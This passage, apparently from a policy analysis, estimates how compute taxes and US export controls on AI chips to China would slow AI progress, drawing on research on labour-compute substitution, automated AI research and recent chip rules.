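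Research compute is the weakest part of the data because the paper has no yearly figures for it. The paper takes each company's training compute from Epoch AI's database and assumes that research compute was always a third of it, the ratio journalists had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-scale experiments the same for every company in every year. The near-zero elasticity therefore comes from how the companies' headcount moved with prices and training compute, and contains no information about how many experiments they ran.

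The ratio is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that final runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, rather than three-quarters. An error of the same size every year would not affect the results, because the method uses only changes. But if a laboratory has changed how it divides its chips, that would bias both estimates, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the experiments model could then be badly wrong.

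Even so, they don't simply prefer the baseline. If the baseline were right, accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. Companies may also have bought more compute per employee because they had come to believe in larger models and investors gave them the money. In the baseline, that would look like a response to cheaper chips.

In the experiments model, even with an elasticity of zero, a laboratory that loses chips can keep its research input from falling by shrinking its experiments and its final runs in the same proportion. It can then run as many experiments as before, each the same size relative to its largest model. It suffers the full fivefold loss if it keeps its final runs at their old size, or if it needs methods that work at the scale of better-supplied rivals. On this model, a tax that shrinks everyone's final runs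 could do less harm to research than an export control whose targets are trying to keep up with rivals.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In a 2025 comment on Josephson's post for Epoch AI, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a fivefold cut in compute would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2 if the number and quality of human researchers stayed the same. If AI systems did all the research, he expected it to slow by a factor of about 3.5. Software that now improves 3x a year would improve about 1.7x a year in the first case and 1.4x in the second.

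These are judgements, although they come with a formula. For human researchers, Greenblatt assumed that progress is proportional to the square root of compute times the square root of the researchers' working speed, so a fivefold increase in either multiplies progress by 2.2. He got almost the same result, 2.0, with an exponent of 0.43, which he derived from survey answers collected for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Such a formula fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1, so it can't be used to test whether labour easily replaces compute.

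In the formula, making researchers faster helps much more than adding researchers. Greenblatt assumes that ten times as many people achieve only about as much as the same people working 3.2 (√10) times as fast. By his numbers, a laboratory would need 25 times as many researchers to make up for a fivefold cut in compute, compared with five times as many in the equal-weights example. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put the research staff of frontier companies in the thousands. Multiplying that by 25 gives tens of thousands, probably more than any laboratory could find at the same level of skill.

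Greenblatt also discussed the trade-off in replies to Archimedes (2025), in *Archimedes's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong. The pseudonymous Archimedes had suggested that a chip shortage might speed up AI worldwide, because labs short of compute work on efficiency and publish what they find. Greenblatt thought these efficiency gains were unlikely to outweigh the loss of compute, since compute for experiments is one of the main drivers of algorithmic progress and perhaps the most important. Another commenter objected that companies had increased their compute more than their staff, so compute might look more important than it is.

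Greenblatt accepted that labour probably matters somewhat more than compute, meaning that a company would rather double its researchers' speed than its compute. He guessed that companies would be indifferent between doubling their compute and making their researchers 1.6 times as fast, though he also found 1.35 times plausible. If the exponents on labour and compute still add up to 1, these guesses imply that a fivefold cut in compute slows progress by a factor of 1.9 or 1.6, respectively. His estimate of 2 is therefore at the upper end of what his comparisons suggest.

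### When AI systems do the research

Greenblatt's figure for automated research is higher because AI researchers also run on chips. A chip shortage would therefore reduce the number of researchers as well as the number of experiments, while a human staff would stay the same size. Labs couldn't compensate by adding AI researchers, because those would need chips too. If researchers and experiments both fall fivefold, research input falls fivefold, whatever the elasticity of substitution between them. Progress slows by less than that because fewer AI researchers would duplicate less of each other's work. Greenblatt's formula adjusts for this and gives a slowdown of 5^0.75, or about 3.3 times. He rounded it up to 3.5, partly because less compute might also make each AI researcher slower.

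Laboratories are giving more of their research work to AI systems. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that its systems did 26% of its R&D work in August 2026 with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the share itself, so it may still be small. But these systems now run on chips that researchers could otherwise use for experiments.

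AI could supply so many researchers that experiments would probably run short before labor did. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (pieces of text) a day. They equate a human researcher's working day to about 500,000 tokens, based on how much text models produced on research tasks of up to eight hours. OpenAI's daily output would therefore match the work of 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level systems need no more compute to run than current ones and that OpenAI uses all of its inference compute for research. With a fifth of that compute, it could still run the equivalent of 4 million researchers.

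With so much labour, the number of experiments could limit progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025), which Forethought labels a rough note, considers an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of about 0.83. With equal weights on the two, unlimited AI researchers could speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. Cutting experiment compute to a fifth would lower that ceiling to about sixfold.

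A commenter under Davidson's note objected that such calculations assume today's laboratories have a reasonable balance of researchers and chips. If the world had the same chips but only one slow researcher, the same formula would give a maximum speed-up of only 30-fold from adding unlimited researchers, which is clearly too low. Compute has grown much faster than staff, so the commenter thought it would be an astonishing coincidence if the two were in balance now. The same objection applies to the table at the start of this section. A laboratory with more chips than its people can use well would lose less from a fivefold cut than the table suggests, and one already short of chips would lose more.

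Better software can partly make up for lost chips by letting each chip run more AI researchers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that the number each chip can run grows about 2.5x a year. At that rate, a laboratory left with a fifth of its chips would need about 21 months to run as many AI researchers as it did before. His range of estimates implies anywhere from ten months to almost four years. Rivals that kept all their chips would also have improved during that time.

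If this feedback is strong enough, progress could accelerate on a fixed number of chips, and a restriction that only stopped the number from growing would no longer hold software back. Cunningham and colleagues measure model capabilities with Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to accelerate in this way. After Anthropic's models had gained 16 points, its staff reported that the company's systems made them about four times as productive. That works out at 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. But they expect the gain per point to rise as the systems improve.

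A self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but he says this figure is not a probability. His model also leaves out the compute used for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would prevent the acceleration. He uses an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, taken from Epoch AI's GATE model. That value and the similar ones in other models draw on estimates of how capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole, which may not apply well to AI laboratories.

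Some evidence suggests that more AI labour soon stops helping much. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. People working on the same problem needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly.

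### Whether small experiments are enough

Much of the disagreement is about whether experiments must grow with the largest models to stay useful. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, and could get better at it with more research. A laboratory could also make each experiment more efficient, choose approaches that need less compute, or look for improvements that need no experiments.

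Whitfill and Wu's experiments model already allows for extrapolation from small runs to large ones. If a run one-thousandth the size of a frontier run is informative enough, a laboratory can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one frontier run. But if that fraction stays the same, the experiments still have to grow as fast as the frontier runs. Researchers avoid the compute bottleneck only if they learn to extrapolate from a smaller fraction each year.

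Published research suggests more researchers may have made up for fewer chips. The compute used in the experiments behind the innovations Barnett studied grew about 2.5x a year, half as fast as the compute used in frontier training runs. If useful experiments had to keep pace with the frontier, their compute should have grown equally fast. However, his figures leave out closed labs and most of the larger follow-up tests.

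The opposing argument is that researchers who rely on small runs choose the wrong methods. Josephson summarises his team's work for Epoch AI as showing that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which a better algorithm helps only up to a limit set by training compute. In that model, if compute stops growing, capabilities eventually stop growing too, however good the algorithms become.

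They also suggest that this may exaggerate the problem. Researchers may have found so many methods that suit large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. In a lasting shortage, researchers would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups do now. Such methods would help a laboratory whose final runs had also shrunk, but they would help less if the laboratory still had to match rivals with far more compute.

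Ho and Whitfill conclude in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data are less reliable than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier estimates of the elasticity inconclusive and describe a test that could replace them. A company would randomly assign different amounts of labour and experiment compute to its research teams and compare their progress. Because this is expensive, they suggest using AI systems in place of some of the human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

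The answer about doubling both would show how much effort duplication wastes, since research input exactly doubles in that case. But the other two answers could hardly distinguish most elasticities. With equal weights, doubling compute alone raises research input 1.33-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.41-fold at 1 and 1.46-fold at 2, and managers can't guess precisely enough to tell these apart. Cutting some teams' compute to a tenth would be much more informative, because their research input would fall by a factor of 5.5 at an elasticity of 0.5, 3.2 at 1 and 2.3 at 2.

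The company would then have to test each team's best methods in a much larger training run. Otherwise a team with little compute could appear to do well by choosing methods that work only in small models.

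## How long a compute tax would delay progress

A commenter under the forum post *Updating my AI timelines* thought a tax on GPUs would obviously delay advanced AI. Another argued that even a worldwide 100% surtax on AI chips would delay it by only months. The surtax would double the price of every chip, but effective compute already more than doubles each year, so developers would soon make up the loss. The two disagreed only about the size of the delay, which can be calculated with a short formula.

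### Why doubling the price costs only months

Suppose a tax at rate t raises the price buyers pay for chips by a factor of 1 + t. Purchases then fall by a factor of (1 + t)^e, where e measures how strongly buyers respond to the price. If e is 1, doubling the price halves the number of chips sold, as it would if every buyer had a fixed budget. If e is 0, buyers pay the tax and buy as many chips as before.

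After this drop, compute grows as fast as it did before the tax, but from a lower level. Developers therefore reach any given amount of compute later, by the time it takes growth to make up the drop:

delay in years = e × ln(1 + t) / ln(g)

With e = 1 and compute growing 5x a year, a 100% tax delays progress by 5.2 months, the time compute takes to double. If software also improves 3x a year and the tax doesn't affect that rate, effective compute grows 15x a year, and the delay falls to its doubling time of 3.1 months.

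| Tax on all AI chips | Delay in compute (5x a year) | Delay in effective compute, software improving 3x | Delay in effective compute, software improving 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.7 months | 1.0 month | 0.7 months |
| 100% | 5.2 months | 3.1 months | 2.1 months |
| 400% | 12 months | 7.1 months | 4.9 months |
| 1,400% | 20 months | 12 months | 8.3 months |

The 25% row uses the rate of the US tariff on Nvidia's H200 chips bound for China. One commenter in the forum thread asked what tax would delay AI by even one year. On these assumptions, it would take a 400% tax if only compute matters, and a 1,400% tax if software keeps improving 3x a year regardless. Another commenter saw a more than 10% chance of controls strict enough to cut the largest developers' effective compute by over 99%. If effective compute grows 15x a year, a 99% cut would delay progress by about 20 months.

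Better price-performance cancels the doubled price after about 21 months, but the delay remains. Untaxed chips would also have become cheaper in that time, so developers are still 5.2 months behind where they would have been without the tax.

The delay could be shorter because a data centre needs buildings, power and networks as well as chips. If chips make up half the cost of computing, a 100% chip tax raises the total cost by only 50%, and the delay falls to three months. A tax on new chips also takes time to have its full effect, because developers keep the chips they own. For a developer whose stock would otherwise grow 5x a year, the delay reaches 3.8 months after one year and 4.9 after two. If training runs stop getting longer and compute growth slows to 3.6x a year, however, the same tax delays progress by six and a half months.

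The value of e is a guess. A laboratory with eager investors might raise more money and buy nearly as many chips as before, which would put e well below 1. A laboratory that depends on its revenue might have to raise its prices, lose customers and cut its chip purchases by more than the tax alone would require.

### A tax that rises every year

A commenter in the same thread noted that a constant tax shifts the growth curve later without making it less steep, and that a longer delay would require reducing its slope. The offsetting tax from the 2023 LessWrong discussion would do this, because it rises each year to cancel the improvement in price-performance.

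Price-performance improves 1.49x a year. Without that improvement, compute would grow about 3.4x a year (5 / 1.49) instead of 5x, if budgets and the length of training runs kept growing as before.

| Years since the tax began | Tax rate | Compute without the tax | Compute with the tax | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 5x | 3.4x | 3 months |
| 2 | 122% | 25x | 11x | 6 months |
| 3 | 231% | 125x | 38x | 9 months |
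| 4 | 393% | 625x | 127x | 12 months |
| 5 | 634% | 3,125x | 426x | 15 months |

With the tax, a thousandfold rise in compute would take 5.7 years instead of 4.3. By then, the tax would have raised the price of chips to nearly ten times what it would otherwise be. The delay would be only 17 months because better price-performance accounts for just a quarter of the growth in compute. Most of the rest comes from bigger budgets, which would keep growing under the tax.

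A compute tax slows growth in effective compute, which also counts software gains, less than it slows growth in physical compute. If software still improves 3x a year, developers fall behind by about 1.8 months each year instead of three, and progress that would have taken a year takes 14 months.

The tax would also be awkward to set, because price-performance improves in jumps. A government that raised the taxed price by a steady 49% a year would have made computation more expensive before mid-2024, while price-performance was flat, and let it get cheaper afterwards. Given Epoch AI's 90% interval for the average improvement, the time lost each year would be between 2.3 and 3.8 months.

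The tax might slow improvements in the chips themselves. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, says that chipmakers may learn to produce more cheaply as they produce more, although he offers this as a reason to consider subsidising compute. If he is right, lower sales would slow gains in price-performance, and the delay would be longer than the table shows.

### When the tax slows software too

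So far we have assumed that the tax does not affect software progress, which is implausible if better methods come from experiments on taxed chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the opposite extreme, in which experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms. It measures capability by the time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

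In their model the time horizon Y depends on effective training compute:

Y = F(A × C)

where C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve according to the research equation from the previous section, with experiment compute E in place of the mix of chips and researchers, and 1 − β in place of φ:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

If β is positive and E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each use a constant share of research compute. They infer that F is a power law because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates. The growth rate of time horizons is then proportional to that of compute, with both measured on a logarithmic scale, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

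They apply this to a slowdown in spending, but it also works for a tax. Under the 100% surtax, with e = 1, laboratories have half as much compute for both training and experiments. The tax doesn't make existing software worse, so the delay starts at about three months. It then grows as the missing experiments slow software progress, and levels off at 5.2 months. Only compute drives progress in this model, so the taxed world eventually reaches each level of progress 5.2 months later than the untaxed one.

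The offsetting tax delays progress more because it keeps reducing the growth of experiments. Software that improved 3x a year would improve about 2.3x, and a year's progress would take 16 months instead of 14. The time horizon, which doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, would double about every nine.

Leaving researchers out of the model makes these delays too long, though perhaps not by much. When Whitfill and colleagues add human labour, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. With their values for labour, the surtax's final delay is four and a half months. A more serious problem is that the model rules out software that improves itself on a fixed number of chips. Whitfill and colleagues say the model holds only until this feedback begins, if it ever does, and after that a tax on new chips could lose much of its effect.

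The evidence for the power law is thin. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because models in a family share the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with training compute along nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. If that levelling is real, slower compute growth would delay progress more. In one of their forecasts, the levelling increases the delay in AI becoming able to do week-long tasks from two years to seven.

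That forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans as of 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the main version, the slowdown means that AI systems reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for an 80% success rate is seven years. Distant milestones are delayed most because developers reach the nearer ones before growth slows. An offsetting tax would also delay distant milestones most, while a constant surtax would eventually delay every milestone by the same few months.

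### Who pays when chips are sold out

The tax causes these delays only if it raises the price buyers pay, and it may not when factories are already making as many chips as they can. Suppose a chipmaker can produce a million chips this year at a cost of $5,000 each and sell them all at $30,000 each. Suppose also that e is 2, so doubling the price would cut sales to a quarter. The government now adds a 100% tax.

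| | Price buyers pay | Chips sold | Chipmaker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $30,000 | 1,000,000 | $25 billion |
| Tax, and the chipmaker keeps its price | $60,000 | 250,000 | $6.25 billion |
| Tax, and the chipmaker halves its price | $30,000 | 1,000,000 | $10 billion |

The chipmaker does best by halving its price. The government collects $15 billion, laboratories get the same chips they would have had, and AI isn't delayed, whereas the formula would have given a delay of more than ten months. In this example the tax could rise to 200% before the chipmaker had any reason to sell fewer chips. An offsetting tax would take two years and nine months to reach that rate.

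The result depends on the numbers used. If buyers responded less to price, the chipmaker would lose fewer sales by passing the tax on, and might prefer to sell fewer chips at a higher price. A chipmaker that had been rationing chips and charging less than buyers would pay could pass on some of the tax without losing sales. Over several years, lower profits would give chipmakers and their suppliers less reason to build factories, so the resulting shortage would come well after the tax began.

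If chipmakers earn more than they need to justify their investment, for example because they have a monopoly, a tax on the excess does not reduce production. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend taxing such profits to raise money. A government that wants fewer chips therefore has a reason to tax something else or to limit the number of chips directly.

The tax burden can also fall on people who don't buy chips. Albrecht argues that investors would respond to a tax on data centres by putting their money elsewhere, which would lower workers' wages.

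### Chips and models in untaxed countries

The surtax in the forum argument was worldwide, but each government sets its own taxes. Suppose the countries that buy three-quarters of the world's AI chips impose a tax that doubles the price, and their purchases halve. If half of the chips they give up go to data centres elsewhere, the world gets 19% fewer new chips, and the delay is about a month and a half. If all of them go elsewhere, which is likely when chips are sold out, the world gets as many new chips as before. Laboratories in the taxed countries can then rent the same chips from abroad.

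*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, predicts that a US tax would do little to slow AI globally. It notes that companies are already looking for sites in Brazil and Mexico, and that the United Arab Emirates has long wanted to become a data-centre hub. Albrecht expects training runs to move to Canada, the Gulf or wherever else electricity is cheap and taxes are low.

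Governments could try to tax the foreign data centres too. In November 2026, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on US technology companies that build AI data centres abroad, though he gave no details and had not yet told his own officials, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. He wanted the companies to build at home, so his tax would move chips to the US without reducing their number. But combined with a domestic compute tax, it would stop these companies from avoiding the compute tax by building abroad.

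A tax at the factory would reach buyers everywhere, since a few firms dominate the production of advanced chips. But it could help any chipmaker it didn't cover. A commenter in the forum thread expected new competitors to sell to untaxed countries, because a chip that only trains and runs AI models is simpler to design than a GPU. The commenter gave the example of Bitmain, a maker of Bitcoin-mining chips that has moved into AI.

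Taxing AI use where the customer lives avoids part of the problem, because the tax no longer depends on where the data centre is. But it would have to apply to foreign companies too. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey objects that a domestic AI tax would make untaxed foreign models more attractive and that enforcing it would require a surveillance apparatus.

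### Taxes for revenue and taxes for delay

Most of the AI taxes that Americans proposed in 2026 were meant to raise money. Korinek and Lockwood set aside taxes that steer AI development or reduce its risks, and ask how governments could fund themselves if AI replaced much human work. They treat stock taxes separately from flow taxes, such as a token tax on the text a model produces.

Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save a tax on hardware for a future in which AI systems produce most economic value and use a growing share of it for their own purposes, because the tax discourages investment in data centres. Until then, they prefer to tax consumers' use of AI and exempt businesses. In their simplest model of that future, the best rate is about 4% of the AI systems' capital each year. Applied to today's chips for five years, this rate would add at most a fifth to their cost, enough to delay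 progress by about six weeks. However, discouraging investment is a drawback when a tax is meant to raise revenue, whereas a tax meant to slow AI would be designed to do it.

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a token tax with the same exemption. At a rate of 10%, a provider that billed a consumer $1 for running a model would owe 10 cents in tax. The paper rates the token tax's risk to innovation as low and that of a tax on FLOP as high. Someone who wants to slow AI would prefer the tax on FLOP, because a token tax on consumers doesn't apply to training runs or experiments. It could slow them only by reducing the revenue that funds them. Serving customers accounts for less than half of Anthropic's compute spending, and the exemption would cover its business customers.

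Some supporters want a compute tax to slow companies' replacement of workers, which is different from slowing laboratories' development of better models. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, quotes the economist and Nobel laureate Simon Johnson as calling the tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation". A tax on businesses' use of AI would slow automation without making experiments more expensive, but Korinek and Lockwood, and Irwin and colleagues, would exempt that use.

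Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons for AI taxes: to make companies pay for harm they cause, to share out gains and losses, and to fund oversight. Their list of possible harms includes catastrophic risk. They also see an advantage in taxes because Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority, while most other regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. But they say a tax on data centres' electricity or water wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of data centres. It might lead companies to develop more efficient ways of training and running models, which is a form of software progress.

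Economists who oppose a compute tax largely agree that it would slow AI where it applies, but they object to the harm it would do. According to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), Pascual Restrepo of Yale points out that AI already helps with drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, all of which a general tax on computing would slow. Albrecht adds that lawmakers would struggle to define taxable compute, because companies could relabel their work to escape a narrow definition, while a broad one would cover everything with a processor. ITIF also doubts that the revenue is needed, because it expects neither mass unemployment nor a collapse of the tax base.

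Gordon and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, from the Tax Policy Center, argues that the goals of slowing AI and raising revenue conflict, because a tax that greatly reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax. The delay formula illustrates this for a worldwide 100% tax on chips, assuming buyers bear all of it and compute grows 5x a year.

| How strongly purchases respond to price (e) | Delay in compute | Revenue, as a share of untaxed spending on chips |
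|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2.6 months | 71% |
| 1 | 5.2 months | 50% |
| 2 | 10.3 months | 25% |

The conflict between delay and revenue is weaker when a government can choose the tax rate. If e is 1, a higher rate increases both, because buyers spend the same total and the government takes a larger share of it. Raising the rate reduces revenue only if e is above 1 and the rate is already high.

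The taxes proposed in Congress are far below such rates. In August 2026, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) suggested a "low single-digit" tax on the gross receipts of US data centres to help affected workers and communities, and said this would not end data-centre development. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) reports that a later draft bill from Senator Ron Wyden leaves the rate open and that Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed 10%. If data centres passed the whole tax on to their customers and e were 1, a 3% tax would delay the growth of compute by a week, and a 10% tax by a little over three weeks.

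Data centres with thin profits might react more strongly than this. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* claims that even a low single-digit rate could bring total taxes above 100% of profits in some parts of the country. Operators who couldn't raise their prices would then stop building there, though they could build in other states or abroad.

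Governments could also withdraw tax breaks. Senator Mark Warner would stop AI data centres from deducting the full cost of their equipment in the first year. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) cites an estimate that this would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. Senate staff estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend roughly $700 billion on data centres in 2026, so an extra $3 billion a year would delay them by a day or two. Virginia has kept its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment and added a tax on the electricity data centres use, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026).

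Mayer Brown, a law firm, expects Wyden to chair the Senate's tax committee in the new Congress. It thinks Congress is unlikely to pass a data-centre tax as a separate bill but could include the tax in a larger one.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill could slow AI without making chips more expensive. It would make AI companies with annual gross receipts of at least $200 million give half their stock to a public fund, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). Investors who expect to keep only half of a company's profits might invest less, and the delay formula can't estimate how much less. The bill would also let a federal commission vote the government's shares and appoint directors to each company's board, and those directors could argue for smaller training runs.

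## How much computing power US export controls have kept from China

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, and the restrictions are much harsher than any tax now before Congress. Chinese companies can still get around them, so their effect on Chinese AI depends on how much computing power they have actually kept from these companies. According to the most detailed public count, Chinese companies could use the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s by spring 2026, roughly a seventh of the world's AI compute. Slightly more than half of that came from smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

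### What China could legally buy

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chip exports to China according to how fast the chips calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then made two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the banned A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. BIS banned those too in October 2023 and set much stricter limits on calculating speed. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, calculated at only about 15% of the speed of the company's best chip at the time.

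The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) estimates China's legal chip purchases under each set of export rules. It converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by an H100's.

| Period | Main chips on legal sale | Chips bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 201,000 | 63,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800, H800 | 238,000 | 155,000 |
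| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,528,000 | 245,000 |

The stricter rule of 2023 hardly changed how much computing power Chinese companies bought legally. They averaged about 13,000 H100-equivalents a month in both of the later periods, because they made up for the weaker chips by buying more than six times as many. But their share of the world's supply shrank, since the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The H20 was also poor for training. It reads data from memory very quickly, which helps most with serving users, and it may be better than an H100 at that job, according to ChinaTalk.

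US policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia's sales of the H20 to China stopped in April, but in December President Trump said the company could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to Asia Financial's *ByteDance, Alibaba 'Looking to Place Big Orders' For Nvidia's H200*.

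BIS turned this permission into a rule in January 2026. It now reviews applications to sell the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. Financial Express (2026) lists the main conditions. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use, and they may not take production capacity away from those customers. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, and chips that enter the US on their way to China are subject to a 25% tariff.

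### The chips in Hong Kong

The US allowed exports of H200s to China, but not many got in. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports, citing two unnamed people, that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips had already passed the American controls. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, and the 600,000 in storage would add about a third to the computing power that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

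Beijing has let some H200s in. CNA reports that several large internet companies received about 10,000 each. It also cites a July report that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference where possible.

Washington had been willing to allow many more chips. It approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, and each could apparently buy up to 100,000, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. That would total up to a million chips, but James adds that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

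US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken of "a paucity of orders" for H200s as China builds up its own chip industry, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Chinese companies still seem to want the chips, because by the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Chinese officials are accepting a shortage now to depend less on American suppliers later, so US controls explain only part of the shortage.

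On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company gave no reason. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia had sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. These sales were 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue.

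The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile. If $2.4 billion had bought all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, but sellers were asking mainland buyers for more than $100,000 per chip, including a share of the server's price. Nvidia may have recorded most of the sales in other quarters, or the stockpile may be smaller than reported.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. In October 2023, BIS banned exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not say whether the ban covered renting out the chips' computing power. Chinese companies took this to mean that renting was legal, and data centres opened in South-East Asia to serve them.

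BIS released a rule restricting remote access to computing power on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the US if they know that it gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). These are companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A licence is also required if the data centre trains models for such companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

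A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H100s to Chinese customers without crossing the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. The National Law Review (2026) uses the same calculation to show that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s are enough to cross it.

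A company that stays below the threshold can still test a few ideas at a time, but it cannot train a frontier model. At 35% of peak speed, 750 H100s could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in about four and a half months, and the published experiments behind any one of the 36 innovations Barnett studied in 17 days or less. A run the size of Grok 4's would take them about 60 years.

The threshold applies to all Chinese customers together at one data centre, or at several that are linked and share work. It does not directly limit how much one customer rents in total. The National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. BIS may grant licences above the threshold case by case, and it exempts some computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and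 social media.

Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot say, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use unless the supplier clears up the doubt. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS also asserts that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

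The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk that chips will be passed on to China. US-owned buyers are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs made in foreign factories.

The rule soon affected non-Chinese customers too. Within a week, Nvidia had paused orders from data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). One of the article's sources described the pause as a stopgap until the government explains how to get a licence. A cloud executive quoted in Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* said nobody knew how to apply. It is too early to tell how much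 rented computing power Chinese companies will lose.

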